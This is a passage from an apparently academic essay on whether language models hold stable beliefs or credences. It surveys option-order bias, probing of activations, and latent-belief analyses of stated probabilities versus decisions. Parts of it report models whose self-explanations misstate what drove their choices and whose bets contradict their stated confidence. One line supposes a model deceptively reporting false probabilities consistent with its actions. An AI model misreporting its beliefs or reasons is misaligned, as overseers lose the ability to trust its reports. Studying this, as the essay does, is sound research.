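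This is a serious problem for the view, since the factorisation implies that dividing by the correct prior would end the flips. The division would leave only the content probabilities, which are assumed to be the same in every ordering. The same option would therefore come first each time, unless two were tied. PriDe, however, approximates each question's prior with a shared one. Suppose the shared prior in our example were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, while the question's own prior was still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the ordering xyzw, the corrected probability would be 0.47 for x and 0.29 for w, so w would still rank below x.

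The remaining flips could therefore have several causes. The 5% sample may estimate the average prior poorly. The estimate may be good, but the model's letter preference may vary from question to question, as the radiator question seems to show. Or the factorisation may be wrong, because the letter prior or the content probabilities change with the order. Ok and colleagues did not separate these causes, so their result is evidence against a single letter bias shared by all questions but does not rule out a bias that varies by question.

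Another test added a known letter preference to every logit on the MMLU questions and estimated the prior again. PriDe largely removed the added preference, whatever its shape. The method can remove the kind of bias it assumes, at least when that bias is the same for every question, so most of the natural instability must be of some other kind.

Huang and colleagues' experiment with 20 options is more direct evidence against the independence assumptions. Rearranging only the 17 less likely options changed about 15% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Under the factorisation, the odds between two options that keep their letters cannot change, even if the question has its own letter prior. Few of the unlikely options could have become the top answer just by moving to a letter with a higher prior.

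### Stable wrong answers

The reversal product reduces flips far more, but it increases stable wrong answers by 6.2 points and accuracy by only 2.8. This comparison makes the method look worse than it is, because about three in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on the right answer. Accuracy rose by less than that share suggests because the model already answered many of these questions correctly in some orderings. A question that goes from right in three rotations to right in all four adds only a quarter of a correct answer, while one that goes from right in two to wrong in all four subtracts half of one.

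The stable wrong answers don't show that the method fails to find beliefs, either. Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer however we order the cities. For nine in ten of the questions that became stably wrong, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often over the four rotations and their four reversals. This fits the idea that the model was leaning towards a wrong answer from the start, but the support is weak because the method combines the probabilities from those same eight queries and so tends to favour an option the model often chose in them.

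A stable choice also doesn't guarantee a stable probability. In the example, the reversal product chooses w in every rotation. If we take the square root of each product, which gives the geometric mean of the two probabilities, and then rescale, w ranges from 0.46 to 0.54. If we rescale without taking the root, w ranges from 0.61 to 0.77. Wei and colleagues use the products to rank options, and taking the root doesn't change the ranking, but anyone looking for a credence would have to choose a scale as well as a method.

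### Finding a stable number or creating one

Averaging over all four rotations gives the same result whichever rotation we start from, because the same four distributions go into the average. This stability comes from the procedure, so it is not evidence of a stable belief. A model that gives the letter A a probability of 0.97 and every other letter 0.01 on every question ignores the content of the options, yet its average gives each option exactly 0.25. A model that had weighed four equally plausible answers would give the same result.

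Other methods achieve stability by construction. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, describe Set-Based Prompting, which changes how a model processes the list so that option order cannot affect the output, and which leaves accuracy essentially unchanged. In one of their own tests, the model wrote an answer without seeing the options, and software matched its words to the most similar option. The flip rate was zero, but accuracy dropped sharply. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes training models to answer consistently across orderings. An existing belief might explain why such a method works, but the method could produce stable answers without one.

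A more informative test is whether averages over different sets of orderings agree. *Bits or permutations?* compared the answer from the four rotations of the option list with the answer from the four rotations of the reversed list. The two sets share no orderings, so the procedure does not guarantee that the answers agree.

| Model | Disagreement between single orderings | Disagreement between averages of four |
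|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, weights stored in 3 bits | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weights stored in 3 bits | 73% | 66% |

The last two rows are a control, in which storing the weights in only three bits damaged both models until their accuracy was close to chance. Two independent random guesses among four options disagree 75% of the time, and the damaged models' averages disagreed only slightly less often. Averaging therefore doesn't produce agreement between separate sets of orderings when a model has little information about the content. The undamaged models' averages agreed on 81% and 85% of questions, so something about the options must influence the answers in both sets. Averaging makes this shared influence easier to see, as it does with repeated measurements.

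But the averages still disagreed on 15 to 19% of questions, which is hard to reconcile with content probabilities that never change. These figures are for the arithmetic mean, which could produce some disagreement when two options are nearly tied, even if the factorisation were true. Averaging log-probabilities is a stricter test, because under the factorisation both sets should then give the same answer. This reduced the disagreement in every setting where the models still performed above chance, but for Qwen3-0.6B with four-bit weights the disagreement was still 27%, compared with 31% for the arithmetic mean. Because the log-probability average uses each question's own rotations and no shared prior, the remaining disagreement cannot come from a poorly estimated prior or from letter preferences that vary by question. At least one of the assumptions must therefore fail in this compressed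 model. Both models are small and answer many questions wrongly, so larger ones might come closer to meeting the assumptions.

Ok and colleagues found a similar limit in the models they tested on all 24 orderings. About one in ten answers that were stable over one set of four rotations flipped over another set in which each option also appeared once in every position. In a smaller group of models, this share fell from 14.6% to 4.6% with the reversal product.

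Even a perfectly fitting factorisation would not establish which factor is the belief. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses the same formula with a different prior. It treats an option's popularity as the bias, divides it out, and calls the remainder a "popularity-free belief". Suppose the model gives Sydney a high probability partly because Sydney is the best-known city in the list. This method would count that part of the probability as bias, whereas PriDe would leave it in the belief about the content.

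The case for removing the effect of the letter is stronger than the case for removing the effect of popularity, because moving Canberra from B to A gives no information about Australia. A city's popularity can be a reason to believe it is the capital, since capitals are often among their countries' best-known cities. Someone who relied on this would be wrong about Australia, but their confidence in Sydney would still be part of what they believed. Before dividing out an influence, we therefore have to judge whether it belongs to the belief, and the output probabilities alone are not enough to make that judgement.

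## The view that the belief is an internal state and the letter a faulty report

Output probabilities alone can't show which influences belong to a model's belief, so some researchers look for the belief in the network's *activations*, the vectors it computes while processing a prompt. This lets them test the view that the model first assesses the options internally and then turns that assessment into a letter in a later step. On this view, the belief is the internal assessment, and the letter probability is an unreliable report of it because the later step can produce the wrong letter even when the assessment is right.

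If the view is right, the model's internal assessment of an option should stay the same when the options are reordered. In the question about radiators, the probability Phi-3-mini gave to the letter for "heat" ranged from almost 1 to 0.32 across four orderings, but its internal assessment of "heat" should have been the same in all four. The view is wrong if the order changes the assessment before the model converts it into a letter.

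### From the option to the letter

In each layer of a transformer, components called *attention heads* copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones. The model computes the answer letter from the vector of the prompt's last token, so any information that affects the letter has to reach that vector.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced this process in three open models in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, using *activation patching*. They ran a model on a question with the correct answer at A, ran it again with the correct answer at B, and saved the activations from the second run. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the saved one. If the model answered B, the saved vector contained the choice. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched decisively at layer 24, and a single attention head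 was responsible. Later layers made the chosen letter more probable.

The process took longer with unusual labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first favoured A, B, C and D in its middle layers, though these labels were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct set at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, token bias could enter after the model has chosen an option, as the view requires. But these experiments used only questions that the models answered correctly, so they do not show where the conversion from position to symbol goes wrong.

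A simpler task tests only whether a model can match an answer it knows to the right letter. The prompt states the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and asks for the letter of the right colour. Every model could write the colour itself, so a wrong letter had to come from the multiple-choice format. A few models did badly. Olmo's base version was near chance after 80,000 training steps and almost perfect after 100,000. When a model fails this task, the distortion enters after the model has settled on an answer.

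The better models were nearly perfect on this task but still made many mistakes on exam questions, so those mistakes cannot be explained by a general inability to match options to letters. Converting an answer to a letter may still be more fragile on hard questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that on datasets where a model did less well, the logit differences between letters were smaller even when its answer was right, and a small letter bias can reverse a small difference.

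Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found more direct evidence of two steps. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on school science questions. A probe, a small separately trained model, could identify the winning option from the activations just after the last option, before the language model reached the word "Answer".

They then shuffled the labels but left the option texts in place. Without retraining, the probe could still predict the position of the selected option from the activations after the last option, but not its new letter. Close to the answer, it could predict the letter but not the position. The models seem to select an option first and look up its letter later.

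This supports the view, but the early activations identify the winner by its place in the list, so the order of the options could already affect which option wins. Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias, so their results don't show whether it affects the first step.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the early signals affect the answer. Replacing the part of the activations that identifies the winner had almost no effect when done just after the last option, but a large effect when done at the final token. A separate signal, at the line break after each option, indicated whether that option was correct. They took two prompts with different correct letters and copied this signal from one prompt to the other, between options with the same letter. When the prompts differed only in their labels, this produced 87% of the full change in the letter's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen.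 The models therefore seem to use an assessment of each option, even if the early record of the overall winner does not control the letter.

### When the assessment itself depends on order

In most current language models, attention runs in one direction, so a token's vector can contain information only from that token and the ones before it. This can make accuracy depend on the order of the prompt. *Lost in the Prompt Order* tested 21 models on reading questions, using the same text with the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last.

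When the passage comes last, the network computes the options' vectors before it processes the passage. The final token can attend to both the passage and the options, but the option vectors contain nothing about how well each option fits the text. Accuracy was nearly the same as when the passage was missing. Models with attention in both directions showed a gap of only 0.02 points.

Two interventions support this explanation. Accuracy fell to 42.5% when the researchers put the passage first but blocked the options' access to it. It rose by 8.2 points when they put the passage last and repeated the options after it. With the passage last, the models could still recall the options accurately. Here the distortion arises before or during the model's assessment of the content, and the letter may accurately report a poor assessment.

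The same restriction applies within a list of options. An option's vectors can contain information about the options before it but not those after it, so moving an option changes what the network can take into account while processing it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* did not test whether this causes option-order effects. But when Huang and colleagues rearranged only the unlikely options, some answers changed even though the leading options kept their letters. Those changes are hard to explain as errors in matching options to letters.

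### What would make an internal state a belief

To show that the letter misreports a belief, we need a way to recognise the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the usual methods for people do not work for language models. Researchers can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and edit every activation in an open model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal marker of how true a sentence is, and give four conditions for calling it belief-like.

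| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | Compare the readings with known facts |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, also for combined sentences, and survive rewording | Compare a sentence with its negation and its paraphrases |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it on numbers |
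| Use | The model uses the representation to produce its output | Edit the activations and see whether the answers change accordingly |

Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes trained for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had tracked some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because other properties follow the same logical rules, such as being true *and* easy to verify online.

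The coherence condition also requires invariance, but of the internal state instead of the output. A model could meet it while its letter probabilities varied with option order. But if readings of the internal state also vary between equivalent wordings, they have the same problem as the letter probabilities.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Moving the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found a direction that was consistent across domains. Coherence, the condition that matters most for a stable credence, was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets, which is a different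 test from reordering a list. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

If the letter often differs from the model's internal assessment, a probe should find correct answers that the model fails to give. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained probes to predict the correct option from the activations at the end of the prompt. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age questions invite stereotypes about age.

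| Question set | Model's accuracy (%) | Probe's advantage (points) | Probe and model agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |

Park and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because the model fails to use knowledge it has. The large gaps are consistent with this, but the probe was trained on the correct answers and may have picked up regularities in the test. On BBQ, "undetermined" is right for about half the questions, and Llama chose it in only 13 to 27% of cases, so a probe can score much higher by learning to favour that option. The probes also transferred poorly between most datasets.

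On the science and social-science questions, the probe hardly improved on the model's own answers. If a shared letter bias often hid a good assessment, the probe should have done better, because a probe trained on correct answers could learn to undo that bias. This counts against the view for exam questions, but the result covers only one place in the prompt and only information that a linear probe can extract.

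Park and colleagues also altered the part of the activations that determines the model's choice so that the choice would follow the probe, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. This intervention would help whenever the probe was more accurate than the model, so the gain does not show that the model had already been using the knowledge signal.

A credence must also come in degrees. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* offers some evidence that activations can represent probabilities beyond those in the output. In this 2026 study, models read sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves between hidden states. After every symbol, an ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations, generally better than they could have if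 the activations represented only the next-symbol probabilities.

These are graded states of the right mathematical kind, but they concern an artificial process rather than facts such as Australia's capital. The study fitted its probes by ordinary least squares, without a penalty on large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that such probes rely mostly on directions that the network does not use to produce its output. The network may therefore contain the information without using it in the way the use condition requires.

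### Stability in Leitgeb's sense

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb connects belief with a different kind of stability. The Lockean thesis holds that someone believes a proposition if their credence in it exceeds a threshold. Leitgeb's Humean thesis adds that the credence must stay above the threshold when they suppose any other proposition that they do not disbelieve. Someone might have a credence of 0.9 that Oslo is in Norway without having ruled out that it is in Sweden. Their credence in Norway falls to zero when they suppose that it is in Sweden, so the belief is not stable.

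Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this yes-or-no condition into a score. Let X be the set of statements that the model does not disbelieve, t the threshold, and P a statement that it believes. The graded stability of P is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{\left|X \setminus \{P\}\right|}$$

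The score is the share of the other statements in X that leave P's probability above the threshold when each is taken as given. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are four other statements. If P's probability given each in turn is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 3/4. Leitgeb's original condition would simply count P as unstable.

A probe gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither, and the model counts as believing the statement if "true" is the most probable class. The threshold is the lowest "true" probability among the believed statements. A second probe gives the conditional probabilities, using the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P."

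Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median average stability across models was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.71 for what drugs treat and 0.74 for what words mean. A statement's probability alone typically predicted less than half of the variation in its stability.

They then compared pairs of statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and a disagreeing user challenged the judgement three times. The probability of the first answer changed more on average for the less stable statements in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

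All of this concerns resilience rather than invariance. The supposition "Given x" and the user's challenges both add something to the prompt, but reordering the options adds nothing. A belief could therefore have a stability of 1 even if its letter probability depended heavily on which option came first.

The scores also depend on how the probe treats "neither". In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. Suppose x is false with probability 0.3, and P is true with probability 0.9 regardless of x. The ordinary conditional probability of P given x is 0.9, but the probability that the conditional is true is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, x would count against the stability of P although it has no bearing on P. A second estimator that leaves out the "neither" share gave scores much closer to 1, though it ranked the statements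 similarly. Dies and colleagues therefore advise against comparing absolute scores between estimators.

### Whether the probe finds a belief or creates one

A probe's readings depend on its training labels as well as on the model. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained a probe for each of 21 models with some fictional or invented statements labelled as true, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They counted how many real facts the probe no longer classed as believed. Labelling invented statements as true generally removed more of these "beliefs" than labelling familiar fiction as true. The models and their activations for those facts had not changed, so this instability was in the probe.

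In a second version, the researchers put 100 such statements into the prompt and asked the model itself. It often withdrew more than half of its earlier judgements. This time the model's input had changed, so the result is evidence about resilience.

A probe's training labels can also leave it unclear what the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers a probe trained only on cases where the true answer is also the one that the instructions prescribe. Such a probe could be detecting either, and high accuracy on similar cases would not show which. Testing it on cases where the two differ can distinguish them. Wong and colleagues do this for letter and position by shuffling the option labels, so their result is more informative than the probe's accuracy alone.

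Tests under paraphrase give mixed results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers, then tested it on new questions with "To be precise, ..." or "Simply put, ..." added before the answers. The probe's AUC was 0.926, where 0.5 is chance. This was a mild test, because the answer itself kept its wording.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a harsher test. An "honesty direction" in the activations had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Swapping individual words reduced performance about as much as translating the question into another language and back. However, the researchers had trained the models on wrong answers, so the direction may be a product of that training rather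 than a normal marker of truth.

The type of change seems to matter. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register left the truth direction largely intact, while negation and a new source of questions caused real failures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise well across logical transformations and tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the internal separation of true from false depends on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

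None of these paraphrase tests changes the order of the options in a list. Wong and colleagues come closest, but they report how often the probe identified the winner, not how much its score for an option changed. A direct test would rotate the options, read each option's internal score in each ordering, and compare how much those scores and the letter probabilities vary. If the view is correct, the internal scores should vary much less. Researchers would need to train the probe on one set of orderings and test it on others, because a probe trained to give the same score in every ordering could produce the stability itself.

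Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that match internal representations to beliefs are too fragile by themselves, and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. The use condition already makes behaviour part of the test. But if a probe gave the same reading in every ordering while the model's answers kept changing, we would still need a reason to trust the probe over the answers, such as evidence that its readings predicted what the model did in other situations.

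## The view that a belief is what many answers jointly reveal

According to *interpretationism*, behaviour is the only test of belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the view. On the constitutive version, having a belief consists in being interpretable in this way. On the other, the claim is only that the two always occur together. Interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett add that attributing beliefs must explain the system's behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Without this condition, a thermostat might count as believing that the room is cold.

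For an interpretationist, only a model's dispositions to act matter, so there is no need to look inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both these dispositions and the model's internal representations.

On this view, each answer is a noisy measurement of the belief, so answers can differ while the belief stays the same. The invariance argument rules out reading the credence off one favoured prompt, but interpretationism doesn't favour any prompt. Keeling and Street found that methods that combine many prompts lack an independent reason to think that the combined number is a credence. Interpretationism offers one, which would be that the number predicts answers that weren't used to calculate it.

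### One number behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder built a test of this kind. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

| Domain | Unknown fact | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a patient from a US health survey has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| The party game Werewolf | Whether a certain player is secretly a werewolf | Whether to vote to eliminate that player |
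| Social science | Whether the average outcome of an experiment is higher in condition A than in condition B | Which condition to prioritise in a follow-up |

For each case, they collected 16 answers, each to a different prompt. One was a stated probability, two were choices on five-step likelihood scales, and 13 were decisions between two actions. The models ran at temperature 1 and reasoned in writing before answering.

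The analysis assumes that all 16 answers depend on one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the *latent belief* about that case. If a<sub>j</sub> = 1 means taking the action that suits the unknown fact being true, such as recommending screening, then

$$\log\frac{P(a_j=1\mid z)}{P(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The slope β<sub>j</sub> determines how sharply the decision responds to the belief, and α<sub>j</sub> shifts the belief at which both actions are equally likely. With invented values of α = 1.4 and β = 2, a model with a latent belief of 0.2 that the patient is ill recommends screening 20% of the time. It recommends screening half the time at a belief of 0.33 and 80% of the time at 0.5.

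The *monotonicity condition* requires β<sub>j</sub> to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can make screening more likely but never less likely. The stated probability follows a different formula, in which individual reports scatter around an average of z, so the latent belief is on the same scale as the probabilities that the model states. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the 16 answers are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

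They estimated each model's α and β values on one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood reports to predict the 13 decisions, and separately inferred z from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

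Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate when the domain or the way of posing the decision had not been used in the fitting. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. An observer who knows how a strong model's decisions relate to its latent belief in kidney screening can therefore predict much of what it will do in a game of Werewolf.

Collecting 15 other answers is often unnecessary. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined, measured as concordance above 0.5. For example, if the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability had 0.86, the ratio would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%. In weak models, the stated probability summarized the other answers considerably less well. These results are good evidence for using the stated percentage as a readout of belief,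 at least after written reasoning. Smolin and Wilder did not test the next-token probabilities of answer letters.

### Three framings of one decision

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in three forms that should lead to the same choice. For example, a patient might have kidney disease with probability p.

- *Threshold:* screen the patient if p is at least 33.3%.
- *Error costs:* missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient. Not screening has an expected cost of 2p and screening one of 1 − p, so screening is better when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.
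- *Bet:* gain two points if the patient has the disease and lose one if not. The expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p > 1/3.

A bet at r to 1 and a cost ratio of r both correspond to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then calculated the tipping point that each model actually used. Weaker models' tipping points differed from the instructed thresholds and between framings, and were often higher for bets. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined.

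On the interpretationist reading, a weak model that gives a 60% chance of disease but rejects a bet at 2 to 1 need not have two beliefs. If its tipping point for accepting bets is 0.7, a latent belief of 0.6 explains both answers. A high tipping point could be reasonable caution about losing. This reading depends on the model accepting bets more readily as its latent belief rises.

That defence preserves the latent belief but weakens the case for calling it a credence. If the same state corresponds to 0.6 when the model reports a probability and to something lower when it bets, the state determines how cases rank but not where they fall on the scale from 0 to 1. The latent belief is 0.6 only because the analysis ties z to stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder themselves suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities.

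### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

A single report can also leave out information that the model uses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked four models how probable a diagnosis was and, in a separate context, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Their first condition is *sufficiency*. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the diagnosis, then the model's decision should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model states 0.3 for 200 patients, then diagnoses the condition in 100 of them and rules it out in the rest. If 45 patients in the first group are ill and 15 in the second, 0.3 is right on average, but the decisions contain information about who is ill that the stated probability leaves out.

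The second condition extends monotonicity to more than two actions. Yamin and colleagues proved that the observed behaviour matches that of some nearly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities if and only if both conditions hold. The proof works without knowing what the decision maker wants, but it assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the true diagnosis. If the value could also depend on the patient's description, suitable desires could explain any behaviour without any beliefs about the disease.

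All 16 combinations of a model and a medical dataset failed the sufficiency test. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5 to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. But choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 combinations and compatible with a weaker form of monotonicity in six. Only Llama on the fever data violated the weaker form.

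These failures are a bigger problem for equating belief with a stated number than for interpretationism. If the report is a noisy measurement of z, a decision based on the same z should add information, just as a second weighing adds information to the first. Smolin and Wilder tested whether z itself, inferred from all 16 answers, was sufficient, and found average relative violations below 5% for highly capable models. Their test was easier to pass because the decision being tested was one of the answers used to infer z.

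Passing would not prove that a model holds the belief, either. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the model's reported probabilities, because a sophisticated enough deceiver could report false probabilities that fit its decisions.

### When confidence and action diverge

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger conflicts. They asked seven models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and recorded both stated confidence and next-token probabilities. They then showed each model the market's probability and had it place a bet, telling it to follow its own beliefs and maximise either expected profit or a risk-penalised version of it.

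A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market gives it 40% should bet that the event will happen. No model, in any setting, bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models bet correctly on artificial problems such as a fair coin toss, so misunderstanding bets was not the main cause. Seeing the market's figure should not reverse the bet either, because a forecaster who gives the market some weight might move from 60% to 50%, which is still above 40%.

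Random errors in measuring confidence cannot explain the GPT results, because they would bring agreement down towards 50% but not below it. Something systematic must have influenced the bets. Each model's bets under the two goals also had a correlation of about 85–90%. This consistency might reflect a stable belief that the confidence questions did not measure, but it could also come from a habit of always betting that an event won't happen, without any belief about the event. An interpretationist would have to show that the supposed belief predicted other actions too.

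In a second experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model with consistent confidence should be more likely to keep the answers it is more confident in. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1, where the model is always less likely to keep them, to 1, where it is always more likely to. When they measured confidence from next-token probabilities, the average score over four question sets ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it kept its least confident answers most often.

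The readouts also ranked differently on consistency than on calibration. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.13, close to the 0.12 for the share of repeated samples, but its consistency score was 0.36, compared with 0.61. Pal and colleagues infer that the readouts do not all measure the same quantity. They find it plausible that existing readouts miss the confidence a model acts on, but also that models have no fixed internal confidence.

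Smolin and Wilder's better results may partly reflect newer models, but their test was also less strict. Their latent-variable analysis fits a separate threshold for each type of decision, so a model can systematically reject good bets and still be predictable. Pal and colleagues checked whether the model took the side of each bet that its confidence directly implied.

Studies of abstention, where a model can decline to answer, are similarly divided. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models state useful confidences but mostly keep answering when wrong answers carry high penalties. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence does guide abstention. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer, report their confidence and then decide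 whether to give the answer to a user. The reported confidence was more closely related to the model's commitment to its answer than to whether the answer was right. It therefore predicts behaviour, as interpretationists require of a belief, but whether a model will stand by its answer may be a poor guide to its credence that Canberra is the capital.

If a model answers despite the penalties, we could explain this by saying that it badly wants to answer. Interpretationists can accept this explanation because they infer beliefs and desires together. But it is informative only if the same desire predicts what the model does in other situations.

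### Superficial belief

Freedman and Toni (2026) draw a weaker conclusion in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They start from Eric Schwitzgebel's *superficialism*, the view that having a belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and not on the underlying architecture. The models they tested chose between two options, such as drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most.

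For every model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to the model's choices on 400 problems, giving each attribute a weight. The formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems. The attribute a model named matched the one with the most influence in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

Freedman and Toni examined 314 cases where the attribute inferred from a model's past behaviour differed from the one the model named. Removing the inferred attribute from the prompt changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named one. Past behaviour was therefore a better guide to what affected the choice than the model's own explanation. This is compatible with stated probabilities performing well in strong models, because reporting a probability is a different task from explaining a choice.

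This study comes closer than the others to testing option order. Each problem appeared in four versions, two with one option at the top as A and two with the other, and the order of the attributes also varied. Three samples per version gave 12 answers per problem. A randomly chosen pair of answers to the same problem agreed 73% of the time on average, slightly above the 70% that a ten-to-two split would give. The 73% figure reflects both reordering and ordinary sampling variation, so it does not show how much of the disagreement was due to order.

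Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak form of belief, limited to the type of decision at hand. Even this falls short of a credence, because the weights describe how much efficacy or safety influences a choice. A formula can give option A an 80% chance of being chosen without the model being 80% confident that A is better.

### What a flexible analysis can hide

A single number z with 13 binary digits could encode all 13 yes-or-no decisions about a case, one per digit, however erratic they were. The monotonicity condition rules out this encoding, because a decision read from the fourth digit would switch back and forth as z rose. Testing on new cases also guards against fitting chance patterns. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves, but neither improved the predictions.

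A good fit does not settle whether Dennett's condition is met. A simple medical formula could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, report it as a probability and compare it with each threshold. A single latent number would predict its answers almost perfectly, yet we could explain the formula fully as an artefact. The case for a language model is stronger because the same analysis applies to Werewolf as well as to patients. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. According to *AI Wellbeing*, many theories of this family imply that systems that are simpler than language agents and cannot write also have beliefs. Some readers will take that as a reason to adopt a stricter standard for belief.

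The analysis has a more specific weakness for option order, because the action in favour of screening is always option A in the kidney-disease prompts. A fixed preference for A would be included in α<sub>j</sub> and would look like a willingness to screen at a lower risk. In the earlier example, with α = 1.4 and β = 2, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of A would lower the tipping point from 0.33 to 0.28. The fit would be just as good, so the preference for A could not be detected from it.

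The view could accommodate a simple letter bias. With two options, the factorisation that Zheng and colleagues used has the same form as Smolin and Wilder's equation, with β equal to 1 and α set by the letter prior. If reordering changed only α, each order would have its own tipping point, and one latent belief would predict the answers in every order.

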